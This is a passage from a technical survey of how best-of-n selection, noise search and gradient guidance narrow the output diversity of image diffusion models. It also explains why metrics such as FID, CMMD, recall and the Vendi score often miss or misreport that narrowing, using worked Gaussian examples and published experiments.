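| All pictures moved 5% closer to the average | 8% | 5% | 62% | 15% | 92% |

FID detected missing classes well because, unlike in the worst case on the circle, dropping a hundred real classes usually changes the mean or covariance. Recall detected them poorly, probably because 200 pictures are too few to outline a region. For gentle shrinkage, recall did better than FID, which was close to useless.

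It was sometimes worse than useless. When Chen compared a mild collapse with a severe one, FID ranked the severe one as worse in only 27% of trials, where guessing would get 50%. In a larger test, with 2,500 pictures per set, shrinking the spread by 10% slightly improved FID, from 19.50 to 19.43. The formula explains why. If the generated pictures' deviations from their mean are multiplied by c, the covariance part of FID becomes

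Tr(Σᵣ) + c² · Tr(Σ_g) − 2c · Tr((ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

and this is lowest at c = Tr((ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)/Tr(Σ_g). Two finite samples never have perfectly aligned covariances, so even if both come from the same distribution, the best c is usually below 1. A little collapse hides some of the sampling noise. Chen was promoting a rival measure, ZID, which also reports whether a set is too narrow or too spread out, but this flaw follows from FID's own formula.

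### Photographs or base-model samples as the reference

Most published FIDs use real photographs as the reference, so they reflect both the base model's own faults and the effects of steering. In the earlier one-dimensional example, if real photographs have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the base model's distance from them is 1.25. The exact tilt's distance from them is only 0.12, even though it has moved 0.62 away from the base model. If the photographs had matched the base model, the same tilt would have made FID worse. A change in FID against photographs is therefore a poor measure of prior drift unless the base model was already close to the photographs.

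The real photographs used for comparison also have to match the prompts. Harrington and colleagues compared their images with COCO, a standard collection of captioned everyday photographs, but warned that their test prompts bore little resemblance to it. They relied mainly on scores for individual images. Jayasumana and colleagues avoid the mismatch by comparing each generated set with real photographs that have the same captions.

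Measuring drift requires base-model samples as the reference. Recall is then the share of base-model pictures that the steered set still covers. Comparing two fresh batches from the base model gives the score to expect when nothing has changed. Even with this reference, the scores count intended narrowing as a loss. To isolate sampling error, a tester could weight a large batch of base samples by exp(λ × reward) and compare the steered set with the weighted batch. In the example, the exact tilt would then score zero. With a large λ, though, a handful of pictures would have almost all the weight, and the estimate would be poor.

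### Sample size and pooling across prompts

FID adds up squared differences, so random errors can't cancel and small samples push it upward. Chen compared two sets of features from real CIFAR-10 photographs, for which the true distance is zero. FID was 24.3 with 2,000 pictures per set and 1.99 with 25,000. Jayasumana and colleagues note that the size of this bias depends on the model, so changing the sample size can change which model ranks first. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) found that FID clearly separated synthetic from real ImageNet pictures only above about 2,000 samples. The convention is 50,000. The 2019 paper on precision and recall found that sample size affects its measures much as it affects FID, and it also used 50,000.

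Steering experiments are usually much smaller, since each picture can take a hundred times the normal compute. Harrington and colleagues had 2,212 images, four for each of 553 prompts, and called FID unreliable at that size. Unlike FID, the estimators behind KID and CMMD have no bias from sample size, although small samples still make them noisy. A mean pairwise distance also has no such bias, even with two pictures per prompt. The Vendi score can't exceed the number of pictures, so comparisons need sets of equal size.

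FID's covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, too many to estimate from forty pictures of one prompt, so researchers pool pictures from many prompts. Pooled scores may barely change even when all the pictures for each prompt become identical. Suppose the eight clusters on the circle are eight prompts, and steering gives each prompt a single repeated picture. The pooled Fréchet distance is then 0.0006 and the pooled pairwise distance falls by 1%, while the pairwise distance within each prompt, averaged over prompts, drops from 0.89 to zero.

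### Better FID without better pictures

FID compares images using features from Inception, a network trained on about a million ImageNet photographs with one main object each, so it is most sensitive to what Inception learned to recognize. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture most affect FID. For portraits, these were mostly outside the face, around seat belts, bow ties and similar accessories, because ImageNet has classes for those and none for people.

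The researchers then lowered FID without changing the generator. They took 250,000 images made by StyleGAN2, an older image generator, optimised each image's probability of being selected, and drew 50,000. FID fell by 42% to 72% across five datasets, and for faces it fell from 5.30 to 1.78. The selected images did not look clearly better, and those with high selection probabilities had visible faults about as often as the rest. When the researchers recomputed the Fréchet distance with CLIP features, it fell by only 4% to 11%. KID, which also uses Inception features, was as misleading as FID.

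This experiment involved only selection, so its result is a concern for anyone who steers sampling that way. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect a similar problem when sampling uses an ImageNet classifier, as it does when the reward is a class probability. They still consider FID dependable for spotting training failures and for comparing small changes to one model, but advise checking improvements with features from a network that wasn't trained on ImageNet labels.

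Chen started from noise and optimised 512 images solely to match the Inception mean and covariance of real photographs. The results still look like noise, yet their FID was 24.7, against 58.6 for a fresh set of photographs. *On Understanding the Role of Deep Feature Spaces* (2024) points out that generators now compete over gaps of less than 5 FID points, and that it is unclear what such gaps mean. *MMoT* (2023) notes that resizing or compressing the images differently can shift FID.

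Part of the evidence for CMMD comes from a comparison with human raters. Jayasumana and colleagues took Muse, a generator that refines a picture in steps, and made a worse version by stopping it early. Raters compared pictures from the same seeds for 1,633 prompts, and preferred the full model 92.5% of the time and the shortened one 6.9%. Lower scores are better on FID, KID and CMMD. The shortened model had the better FID, at 18.42 against 21.40, and also the better KID. Only CMMD matched the raters' preference, at 0.721 for the full model and 0.951 for the shortened one. This is strong evidence against using FID alone to judge picture quality, but the test covered one pair of models and did not assess variety.

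CMMD may also be a weaker test of variety than its formula suggests. If the CLIP features have unit length, as they usually do, no two are more than 2 apart. A kernel with σ = 10 is then almost exactly 1 − ‖x − y‖²/200, and CMMD becomes roughly ten times the squared distance between the two average features. Two sets with the same average would therefore get a CMMD near zero, even if one were much more varied than the other.

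The rewards PickScore and HPSv2 are built on CLIP, and CLIPScore uses CLIP directly. If steering with one of these rewards exploits an error in CLIP's features, CMMD and truncated CLIP entropy may share the error, because they use CLIP features too. Computing metrics on DINO features is a sensible second check.

### Diversity scores and people's judgements

Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, collected 24,591 judgements of which of two image sets was more varied. Their pilot study showed that this question is vague unless it names an attribute, such as the material of a chair. The pilot used sets for which the researchers had fixed the right answer. With four images per set, annotators were right 30% of the time when asked about variety in general and 82.5% of the time when asked about a named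 attribute. With eight images per set, they were right only 53.3% of the time when asked about a named attribute, but this rose to 77.9% when they were asked to count the variants first.

Albuquerque and colleagues then tested the Vendi score on pictures from five generators. It agreed with people about which set was more varied about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, since ties were left out. Agreement rose to about 80% for the quarter of comparisons in which people had counted clearly more variants in one set. Inception features worked well when a model kept producing nearly the same picture, but poorly when the background changed and the animal stayed the same. A set of steered coffee-cup pictures could therefore get a good Vendi score by showing the same cup on forty different tabletops.

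People's judgements match diversity scores more often when the difference in diversity is large. Harrington and colleagues optimised the starting noise to make sets of four pictures more varied, and showed these sets to participants beside ordinary samples. Across three models, the optimised set won on 85% to 90% of prompts. The optimisation had raised the DINO distance by 50% to 90%, so the difference must have been easy to see.

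*Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.91 between mean face similarity and the choices of 25 people over 22 pairs of images. Each pair compared an image from ordinary Flux with one from a method for making faces differ, and the two groups' scores barely overlapped. The correlation may therefore show little more than that both people's choices and the similarity score separate the two groups.

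Harrington and colleagues' experiments also show that diversity scores can be exploited just as rewards can, so a score is more trustworthy when the sampler didn't optimise it. Optimising DreamSim distance sometimes blurred a picture, which increased its distance from the others without adding anything new. Optimising colour differences produced plain backgrounds in different colours. When the researchers optimised Vendi or the log-determinant score, participants found the sets more varied than those made with DINO distance.

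These studies support using diversity scores to detect large losses of variety, but give little reason to trust small differences in score. The sample sizes in the table below are rough guides, and a tester should take each measurement on two batches from the base model to see how much it varies by chance.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | Changes in the mean and covariance of Inception features, including many missing classes | Direction of the change; mild shrinkage; any change that keeps the mean and covariance | 50,000 by convention; unreliable near 2,000 |
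| KID | Much the same as FID, plus some differences in skew | Mild shrinkage; faults that Inception's features ignore | No bias from sample size, but noisy when small |
| CMMD | Shifts in average CLIP features; loss of picture quality | Changes in variety that leave the average alone; errors shared with CLIP-based scorers | No bias from sample size, but noisy when small |
| Precision | Pictures outside the reference region | Lost variety | 50,000 by convention |
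| Recall | Reference pictures that the set no longer covers | Gaps hidden by one stray picture's large ball | 50,000 by convention; weak on missing classes at 200 |
| Inception Score | Missing classes; pictures with no clear class | Variety within a class; distance from any reference | Thousands, across many classes |
| Mean pairwise LPIPS or DINO distance | Pictures growing alike within a prompt | Broken but varied pictures; one outlier can raise it sharply | At least two per prompt, over many prompts |
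| Vendi score | Fewer distinct kinds of picture | Broken but varied pictures; small gaps that people notice | Equal-sized sets, since the score can't exceed n |
| Truncated CLIP entropy | Shrinkage along the widest directions | Lost modes that leave the covariance unchanged; broken but varied pictures | More pictures than the m directions kept |

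## Best-of-n selection and noise search

Best-of-n runs the base model unchanged and discards all but the highest-reward image. It is the easiest steering method to analyse because the distribution of the image it keeps has an exact formula.

### The distribution of the winning picture

Let F(s) be the probability that one picture from the base model scores s or less. If a program makes n pictures independently, the probability that all of them score s or less is F(s)ⁿ. This is the cumulative distribution of the best score, and it gives the density of the picture that the program keeps:

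pₙ(x) = n · F(r(x))ⁿ⁻¹ · p_base(x)

F is at most 1, so no picture can become more than n times likelier than under the base model. A kind of picture the base model makes once in a billion samples appears at most about once in four million with n = 256. This bound quantifies Ma and colleagues' argument that selection keeps individual pictures plausible. Most pictures become rarer. One with the median score is half as likely at n = 4 and about 2,000 times less likely at n = 16. At n = 256, only the top 2% of pictures by score become likelier.

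The KL divergence follows from the same formula. Write u for F(r(x)), the share of base pictures that score no higher than x. Among base samples, u is uniform between 0 and 1. Among winners its density is n · uⁿ⁻¹, and the average of log u is −1/n. So

KL(pₙ ‖ p_base) = E[log(n · uⁿ⁻¹)] = log n − (n − 1)/n

This KL divergence is 0.64 nats at n = 4 and 4.55 nats at n = 256, regardless of the scorer or base model. Ranking pictures by a meaningless checksum of their pixels would also give 4.55 nats at n = 256, although the pictures would look as varied as before. For best-of-n, KL therefore measures how strict the selection is, not how much visible variety it removes.

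The formula assumes that no two candidates tie. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound in general, although many papers on language models had treated it as exact. If there are two equally likely outputs and one is better, KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. Two generated images are practically never identical, but a coarse scorer can give many images the same score. Suppose a yes-or-no check passes 10% of the base model's images and the program breaks ties at random. Even with an enormous n, the winners are a random sample of that 10%, so KL levels off at log 10, or 2.3 nats. A finer scorer would keep narrowing the set as n grew.

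Best-of-n is also an exact tilt of the base model, but by rank. Replacing r(x) with log F(r(x)) and λ with n − 1 in the formula for p* gives pₙ. Using ranks limits the damage from extreme reward errors. If a picture occurs once in a million samples and its score is 1,000 points too high, as in the earlier example, a tilt with λ = 1 would return it almost every time, whereas best-of-256 would return it at most once in about 3,900 runs.

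When scores have no such outliers, the two kinds of tilt can be very close. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under its assumptions, best-of-n and the optimal KL-constrained solution become equivalent for long outputs if n grows exponentially with their length. They are already close in the earlier Gaussian example, where the base model has mean 0 and variance 1 and the score is highest at x = 1:

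| | Mean | Variance | Average score | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three | 0.67 | 0.35 | −0.46 | 0.43 |
| Exact tilt, λ = 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.44 | 0.44 |

So in this example, nearly all the variety that best-of-n loses is intended narrowing. But a large n implies a very strong tilt, and a user who asks for the best of 256 pictures probably doesn't think of that as choosing λ. Matching the KL of best-of-256 here would require a λ of about 4,500, which would reduce the standard deviation from 1 to about 0.01.

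### When a minority style always wins

Suppose 10% of the base model's coffee cups are backlit on a dark table, and the aesthetic predictor scores all of these above every other picture. Best-of-n then selects a picture in a different style only if none of the n candidates has this style, which happens with probability 0.9ⁿ. The same calculation applies to a fault that the predictor scores highly, such as a cup with two handles on one side. The last column assumes that 1% of base pictures have the fault and that these always score above the rest.

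| n | KL from base | Share of winners in the favoured style | Share of winners with the favoured fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 34% | 4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 81% | 15% |
| 64 | 3.17 | over 99% | 47% |
| 256 | 4.55 | over 99% | 92% |

Out of forty winners, about 14 would be backlit cups at n = 4, about 33 at n = 16 and probably all forty at n = 64. With 64 candidates, about six are backlit cups, and the program picks the highest-scoring one. If the scorer also favours one camera angle, the winners will then tend to share that angle too.

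As the last column shows, the n-times bound protects well against pictures that the base model almost never makes, but poorly against ordinary faults, which every generator produces now and then. *Flash-BoN* (2026) gives an example in which ImageReward was used both to select the winner and to evaluate the result. The winning picture had the highest ImageReward score even though it contained a banana that violated the prompt. Because the same model was used for both steps, its error was counted as a success.

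*Flash-BoN* also notes that when the generator makes similar pictures from every seed, the scorer's candidates differ little. Best-of-n then helps little and barely reduces variety, even though its KL is the same as it would be with more varied pictures.

### Recall fell while precision rose on ImageNet

Ma and colleagues ran the most detailed test of how heavy selection affects a whole set of images. Their base model, SiT-XL, generates 256 × 256 pixel ImageNet images from a class label instead of a text prompt. They used a deterministic sampler, so the starting noise was the only source of randomness, and mostly left classifier-free guidance off. For each image in the final set, they tried 2, 4, 8 or more starting noises, up to 256, using 50 model evaluations for each. They then generated the final image from the best noise with 250 evaluations, for a total of 13,050 per image at the largest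 setting. They computed each FID and Inception Score from 50,000 final images, with the ImageNet training set as the reference for FID.

Two classifiers scored the pictures. One compared a picture's CLIP features with text descriptions of the classes, and the other was a linear classifier on DINO features. In both cases the score was the classifier's raw output for the intended class.

The Inception Score kept rising as the number of candidates grew, but FID improved more slowly and, past a certain point, began to worsen. Ma and colleagues computed precision and recall to find out why. Precision rose with more search, while recall fell.

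The rising Inception Score is weak evidence of quality, because the scorers used for selection measure almost the same thing. Precision and recall are more informative. Precision rose, meaning that more of the selected pictures fell within the region of the real photographs, but recall fell, meaning that together they covered less of that region. This pattern fits a loss of variety much better than an increase in broken pictures.

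Ma and colleagues give the same explanation. Their classifiers rate each picture alone, so the procedure doesn't reward a picture for differing from the others. As the search grows, the selected noises cluster where the classifier's output is highest. Ma and colleagues call this "verifier hacking" and say that the noises overfit the classifier's biases and the set as a whole loses variance. They think the loss of variance matters more for FID.

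Simple arithmetic supports them, since FID can turn upward even if the scorer makes no mistakes. In the Gaussian example with real photographs at mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the score is correctly highest for the most typical photograph. The Fréchet distance from the photographs falls from 1.25 for the base model to 0.12 for best-of-three, then rises to 0.24 for best-of-256, because selection first removes pictures that are too far from the photographs and later removes variety that the photographs have.

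If the problem comes from rating pictures one at a time, a selector that scores the whole set should avoid it. Ma and colleagues tried this by using FID as the selector. The program started with 1,024 random pictures and computed the mean and covariance of their features. It then generated several candidate batches, computed the set's FID with each one added, and kept the batch that gave the lowest. It repeated this until the set held 50,000 pictures. FID improved substantially as the budget grew.

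The result shows that selection doesn't have to make FID worse, but it is much weaker evidence that the pictures were more varied or better. The program optimised the same number that Ma and colleagues reported, and they did not report recall for these sets. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had already cut FID sharply through selection alone, without clearly improving the pictures. Ma and colleagues call their experiment a proof of concept, because in practice the final test is usually unknown during sampling. A more convincing test would select batches with one measure of the whole set and check them with another, such as recall on DINO features.

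### Staying close to one starting noise

To slow the loss of variety, Ma and colleagues also tried zero-order search. Each picture starts from its own random noise, called the pivot. The program picks N other noises at a fixed distance from the pivot, generates a picture from each, and scores the pictures. The best noise becomes the new pivot, and the program repeats these steps. Extra compute goes into more rounds, as raising N above four helped little.

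Zero-order search keeps more variety among the forty coffee cups because each run improves the picture it started with. A run that begins with an espresso glass seen from above mostly tries slightly different espresso glasses, so the forty results keep some of the variety of their starting points. In best-of-256, by contrast, each run samples the base model's whole range of pictures, so each is likely to find a backlit cup.

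This protection depends on how far the search travels. When Ma and colleagues compared three step sizes, with two neighbours per round, the largest gave the best Inception Score, but its FID began to rise after about 1,000 evaluations. The smallest gave slightly worse results and used compute less efficiently. A run that takes large steps can move away from the espresso glass and reach the region that scores highest, just as best-of-n does.

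Their other local method, search over paths, branches from partly denoised pictures:

1. Start from N random noises and denoise each until little noise remains.
2. Make M copies of each partial picture and add different fresh noise to every copy.
3. Denoise the copies to slightly below the previous noise level, score the predicted clean pictures and keep the best N.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no noise remains, then return the best of the N finished pictures.

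The best N was larger for larger budgets. Ma and colleagues report that both local methods reduced the FID problem "to some extent" while the Inception Score continued to rise. They used zero-order search to get the best FID and best-of-n to get the best Inception Score.

The path search does not seem very local. On a scale where 0 is a clean picture and 1 is pure noise, the search starts at 0.11, goes back up to 0.89 and then comes down to 0.08. Stecklov, El Rimawi-Fine and Blanchette (2025), in *Inference-Time Compute Scaling for Flow Matching*, object that going back up to 0.89 destroys nearly all the information in the partial picture, so the method is close to best-of-n. On the straight path that flow models use, a picture at 0.89 is 11% picture and 89% noise. The objection seems right about most of the detail, though a faint trace of the layout might survive and help keep the runs different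 from one another.

Local search may lose variety more slowly partly because it selects less strongly. On text prompts, for instance, both local methods usually ended with slightly lower rewards than best-of-n with the same compute. Ma and colleagues plot FID and Inception Score against compute. To show that local search offers a better trade-off between score and variety, they would need to compare recall between methods that had reached the same score.

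### Searches in which FID kept improving

Several later papers report that more search improved FID or at least did not worsen it. The experiments differ in the amount of search, the scorer's task and the selection method, so the findings do not necessarily conflict.

The compute budget most likely explains the results of Stecklov and colleagues. They used a version of the same base model, SiT-XL/2, and one of their scorers was also a DINO classifier. Their noise search generates several finished images from one starting noise by adding different noise along the way. It keeps the best image, returns to a saved point 20% of the way along its sampling path, and branches again. Later rounds start at 40%, 60% and so on up to 95%. With the DINO scorer, FID fell as compute increased, and noise search beat best-of-n.

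However, Stecklov and colleagues tried only 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the normal compute, and gains were already levelling off at 8. Ma and colleagues went up to 256 candidates, and even in their large-step search, FID did not rise until after about 1,000 evaluations, or some 15 to 20 candidates at 50 evaluations per picture. Stecklov and colleagues may have stopped before FID began to rise. They also calculated each FID from only 1,024 pictures, few enough that a slight loss of variety could improve the score.

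The choice of scorer also affected whether FID improved, even at these small budgets. When Stecklov and colleagues replaced the DINO classifier with the Inception Score, more search did not meaningfully reduce FID. This comparison is the cleanest evidence of the scorer's effect because the base model and budgets were the same.

In Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search*, the scorer had a different job. The base model was unconditional, meaning that it took no class label, so a classifier had to steer it toward the right class. The program used the classifier's gradients to adjust pictures and then applied best-of-n. A second version used one classifier for the gradients and another for the selection, so that a picture that fooled the first might not fool the second. A further classifier measured accuracy. The results are averages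 over two classes:

| Measure | Classifiers | 2 candidates | 4 candidates | 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | One | 188.5 | 171.5 | 155.7 |
| FID | Two | 178.4 | 151.2 | 127.8 |
| Accuracy | One | 25.6% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| Accuracy | Two | 29.7% | 37.5% | 49.2% |

FID fell at every step, but even at the best setting, less than half the images showed the right class. Replacing an image of the wrong class with one of the right class brings the set closer to the reference, almost regardless of how varied the images are. SiT-XL already receives the class label, so Ma and colleagues' classifiers had far fewer such errors to remove, and further selection reduced the variety within each class. The table stops at eight candidates, so it can't show whether FID would also start to rise with more.

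Zhang and colleagues also tested two kinds of tree search, in which each partial picture is a node and each denoising step a branch. Breadth-first search denoises many pictures together. One version drops low-scoring pictures along the way without copying the rest, and another gives high-scoring pictures more descendants. Both versions needed less compute than best-of-n to get the same results. Depth-first search works on one picture at a time. If the predicted score falls below a threshold, it adds noise again and retries from there. On text prompts, depth-first search needed up to half the compute of best-of-n.

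The threshold might also help variety, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this with repeated seeds. A program that accepts the first good enough picture does not favor the highest scores. It resembles the yes-or-no check described above, where even unlimited search leaves the passing pictures in their original proportions. This benefit would disappear if the user kept raising the threshold.

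A third explanation is the program's selection rule. In *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025) built two versions of one tree search. In each round, the program moves down the tree to a partial picture, adds a new branch, denoises it to the end and scores the finished picture. It then uses that score to improve its estimates for every partial picture on the path. Most methods instead score a Tweedie estimate of the finished picture, but Jain and colleagues found that Tweedie estimates were essentially random at high noise levels, even in two dimensions.

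The sampling version, DTS, chooses branches at random, favoring those with higher estimated value. For bounded rewards, Jain and colleagues prove that its samples converge to the reward-tilted distribution as the number of rounds grows. The search version, DTS*, looks for the highest reward. They tested only DTS on FID, generating chosen classes of MNIST digits and small CIFAR-10 photographs. It matched the FID of the best competing method with up to 10 times less compute. DTS* matched the rewards of best-of-n with up to 5 times less compute.

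In DTS, more compute reduces sampling error while λ stays the same, so the outputs approach a fixed target and then stop narrowing, whereas a larger n in best-of-n changes the target. Class generation also suits FID well, because if the reward is the log probability of a class and λ = 1, then by Bayes' rule the tilted distribution is the base model's distribution for that class. A more accurate sampler should therefore come closer to real pictures of that class. With an aesthetic score and a high λ, even a perfect sampler could give a worse FID.

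*Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search* (Ramesh and Mardani, 2025) searches over the fresh noise that a stochastic sampler adds at every step. Each step has 20 rounds of search. In each round, the method proposes four noises, scores the Tweedie estimate that follows from each, and moves to the best. Each proposal has a 40% chance of being a new random draw and is otherwise close to the current noise. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, this raised the average probability of the correct class from 0.38 to 0.99, compared with 0.55 for best-of-four. The comparison is uneven, because the search used 1,440 evaluations per picture and best-of-four used 72. With 1,440 evaluations, best-of-n could have tried 80 candidates.

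Ma and colleagues saw recall fall under best-of-n, which uses no gradients and leaves the model unchanged. Ramesh and Mardani are therefore wrong to argue that their method avoids mode collapse because it uses no gradients and only searches at sampling time. They did not measure FID or any other property of the whole set. The n-times bound is guaranteed only for independent draws from the base model, so it can fail when a search makes repeated small moves. With a large step size, Ramesh and Mardani's search sometimes reached noises far outside the normal range. Rewarding brightness then produced entirely white pictures, and rewarding compressibility produced pictures of a single colour.

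## Gradient guidance toward a reward

Gradient guidance adds a push toward higher reward at each denoising step. A known formula gives the push that would make the finished pictures follow the reward-tilted distribution exactly, but this push usually takes too much computation. The common approximation can make pictures far too similar, even when the scorer makes no errors.

### The exact push

Suppose the sampler has reached a partial picture x at time t, where t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished picture. A stochastic sampler could still finish x in many ways. Exact guidance averages the exponential of the reward over all these endings:

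hₜ(x) = E[exp(λ · r(ending)) | current state x]

It then adds σₜ² · ∇ log hₜ(x) to the drift of the stochastic sampler, where σₜ is the strength of the fresh noise, or half that term to the drift of the matching deterministic sampler. At every time t, the density of the guided partial pictures is the base model's density times hₜ, up to a constant. At t = 1 the picture is already finished, so the factor is exp(λ · r) and the samples follow p*. Mathematicians call this construction the Doob h-transform.

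Dandapanthula and Boffi explain that the result requires the finished picture to be independent of the starting noise. A "memoryless" schedule, σₜ = √(2(1 − t)/t), achieves this by adding very large amounts of noise early on. Because this schedule is infinite at t = 0, practical samplers add less noise.

The exponential gives rare good endings a lot of weight. Suppose 1% of the endings of a half-finished picture of a coffee cup score 2, the rest score 0, and λ is 5. The average reward is only 0.02, but log hₜ divided by λ is about 1.08. Exact guidance can therefore steer toward the rare ending long before it becomes likely. To estimate hₜ by simulation, a program would have to finish the picture about a hundred times at every step just to see one such ending. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) describes such estimates as unstable and high in variance.

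### One ending in place of many

The usual shortcut, plug-in estimation, is to predict the finished picture k times and average exp(λ · r) over the predictions. When k is 1, as it often is, the logarithm cancels the exponential, and the sampler follows the gradient of λ · r for a single prediction. The random differences between predictions average out over many small steps, but the sampler then follows the gradient of the average reward instead of the gradient of log hₜ.

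The earlier Gaussian example, with base mean 0, base variance 1 and reward −(x − 1)², shows what this changes. Let m be the mean of the possible endings and Vₜ their variance. Apart from constants, the two methods climb these functions:

exact: −λ(m − 1)² / (1 + 2λVₜ)

shortcut: −λ(m − 1)²

With λ = 1, Vₜ starts at 1, so the shortcut at first pushes three times as hard as exact guidance. The excess disappears only as the picture nears completion. Exact guidance pushes more gently early on because some of the endings would land near the best value anyway. Scoring the Tweedie estimate instead of a random ending gives the same push in this example because Vₜ does not depend on x.

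Dandapanthula and Boffi solved the equations for a deterministic sampler with the memoryless schedule. For a base variance V, the exact tilt has variance V/(1 + 2λV), while the shortcut leaves V · e^(−2λV). The exact tilt moves the mean a fraction 2λV/(1 + 2λV) of the way to the best value. The shortcut moves it by

√(πλV) · e^(−λV) · erfi(√(λV))

where erfi is the imaginary error function. This exceeds 1 once λV is above about 0.854, so the mean overshoots the best value. The table uses V = 1. Its last column solves the same equations for a stochastic sampler.

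| λ | Exact tilt: mean, variance | Shortcut, deterministic | Shortcut, stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17, 0.83 | 0.19, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.333 | 1.08, 0.135 | 0.86, 0.245 |
| 5 | 0.91, 0.091 | 1.16, 0.00005 | 1.00, 0.050 |

At λ = 1, the deterministic shortcut has an average score of −0.14, better than the exact tilt's −0.44, so a comparison by reward alone would rank the faulty sampler first. But its KL divergence from the base model is 1.15 nats, compared with 0.44 nats for the exact tilt. The scorer here has no errors to exploit, so the extra narrowing is diversity collapse caused by the sampler.

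Adding fresh noise during sampling reduces the collapse. As λ grows, the variance approaches half its correct value in the stochastic version but shrinks exponentially in the deterministic version.

Practical noise schedules leave some correlation between the starting noise and the finished picture. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that this has the opposite effect, moving the mean too little and leaving too much variance. If the squared correlation is 0.5 and λ = V = 1, their formulas give the shortcut a mean of 0.45 and a variance of 0.37. The variance is nearly right, but the mean is well short of 0.67. The 0.135 in the table therefore applies to one idealised sampler, and real samplers may narrow the distribution less.

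### More endings help slowly

The plug-in estimate becomes exact with enough endings, but raising k has a limited effect on the samples. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that each sample from the k-ending method can be paired with one from the one-ending method so that no pair is further apart than a constant times √(log k). The constant doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

This is because the k-ending push is a weighted average of k pushes, with more weight on the endings that score well. A weighted average can't lie beyond its most extreme member, and the largest of k standard normal draws averages at most √(2 log k). Going from 8 endings to 64 takes eight times as much computation but raises this limit by only 41%. The one-ending error, however, grows in proportion to the distance between the predicted ending and the best value, so extra endings help least where the push is most excessive.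 A few endings may still be enough to correct a small error, because the theorem limits the size of the correction but doesn't show that it is always too small.

*Steepest Guidance* examines the REINFORCE estimator, which needs no gradient of the scorer and so works with any reward. With a Gaussian base and the reward r(x) = x, the plug-in estimate was unbiased, but REINFORCE had a large bias. The paper's proposed method follows the gradient of the average reward, which can be estimated without bias. However, the one-ending shortcut follows the same direction on average, so an unbiased estimate of it does not lead to the reward-tilted distribution. In the Gaussian example, even a perfect estimate would give the stochastic column of the table, with a variance of 0.245 instead of the 0.333 that the tilt requires.

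Making the predicted ending deterministic doesn't prevent the loss of diversity either. Flow map reward guidance scores the one ending that the noise-free sampler would reach from the current state. Dandapanthula and Boffi find that the mean of its samples never overshoots, but their variance is V · e^(−2πλ√V), which also shrinks exponentially with λ.

### Guidance and distant modes

The shortcut can also fail to steer a picture toward a different kind of object with a higher reward. Suppose the scorer gives espresso glasses a higher reward than mugs, and a partial picture is already turning into a mug. Its predicted final pictures are almost all mugs, so their gradients only point toward a better mug. Exact guidance includes the small chance of a glass, weighted by exp(λ · r), and can steer the picture toward one.

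Dandapanthula and Boffi prove this for a base model with two equal clusters, one on each side of zero. The reward is 0 for positive numbers and −R for negative ones. The probability of ending on the better side is then:

- 1/(1 + e^(−λR)) under the exact tilt
- 1/2 under plug-in guidance, for any finite k
- 1 − 2^(−n) for the best of n plug-in runs

Plug-in guidance has no effect here because the reward is flat on both sides, so its gradient is zero. Selection works because it compares the reward values directly. It should find the better side 94% of the time with four runs and 99.6% with eight. In simulations, it did so 93.1% and 99.6% of the time.

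The flat reward is an extreme case because no method that depends on its gradient could succeed. When Dandapanthula and Boffi used a smooth reward centred on the positive side, guidance sent more samples there. The theorem shows that guidance can fail completely to choose between modes, but not how often this happens with a learned scorer.

Best-of-n isn't an exact remedy, because the share of samples it takes from the better side, 1 − 2^(−n), does not depend on λ. If λR = 1, that share should be 73%, but it is 75% with two runs and 94% with four. The n that gives the correct share is log₂(1 + e^(λR)), which a user can calculate only if they know the modes and their rewards.

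If both failures occurred together, forty steered cups might include mugs and glasses in about the original proportions, but with the cups of each type nearly identical. FID could almost entirely fail to detect this, as in the earlier eight-cluster example.

### Reward damping

Since the shortcut pushes too hard by a known factor in the Gaussian case, Dandapanthula and Boffi divide by that factor. They replace λ with

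λₜ = λ / (1 + 2λVₜ), where Vₜ = V(1 − t)² / ((1 − t)² + t²V)

With λ = V = 1, the strength is 0.33 at the start, 0.5 halfway through and 1 at the end. Damping needs no extra compute, and for a Gaussian base with the same variance in every direction, it recovers the exact tilt, which no smaller constant λ does. But V has no single correct value for a distribution of pictures, so the user has to tune it. Damping also can't replace selection, because it only rescales a gradient that may contain no information about distant modes.

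Dandapanthula and Boffi tested the two remedies together in two dimensions. The base model drew points uniformly from the 18 filled squares of a checkerboard, and the reward was a smooth bump around one point, with λ = 10. They could sample the exact tilted distribution by rejection, so they knew the correct result. The covariance trace is the sum of the variances in the two directions.

| Method | Mean reward | Covariance trace |
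|---|---|---|
| Exact tilt | 0.914 | 0.457 |
| One ending | 0.764 | 1.930 |
| Eight endings | 0.804 | 1.397 |
| Best of two guided runs | 0.914 | 0.520 |
| Best of four guided runs | 0.978 | 0.107 |
| Best of four, with damping | 0.920 | 0.429 |

Plain guidance left the points too spread out here, because many stayed in distant squares. Best-of-four concentrated them too much, with the highest reward in the table but less than a quarter of the correct trace. Adding damping raised the trace to 0.429, but best-of-two without damping was about as close to the exact tilt overall. The test shows that selection and damping can offset the two failures, but not how to set them for pictures, where there is no equivalent of the table's first row to compare with.

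### The FLUX.1 experiments

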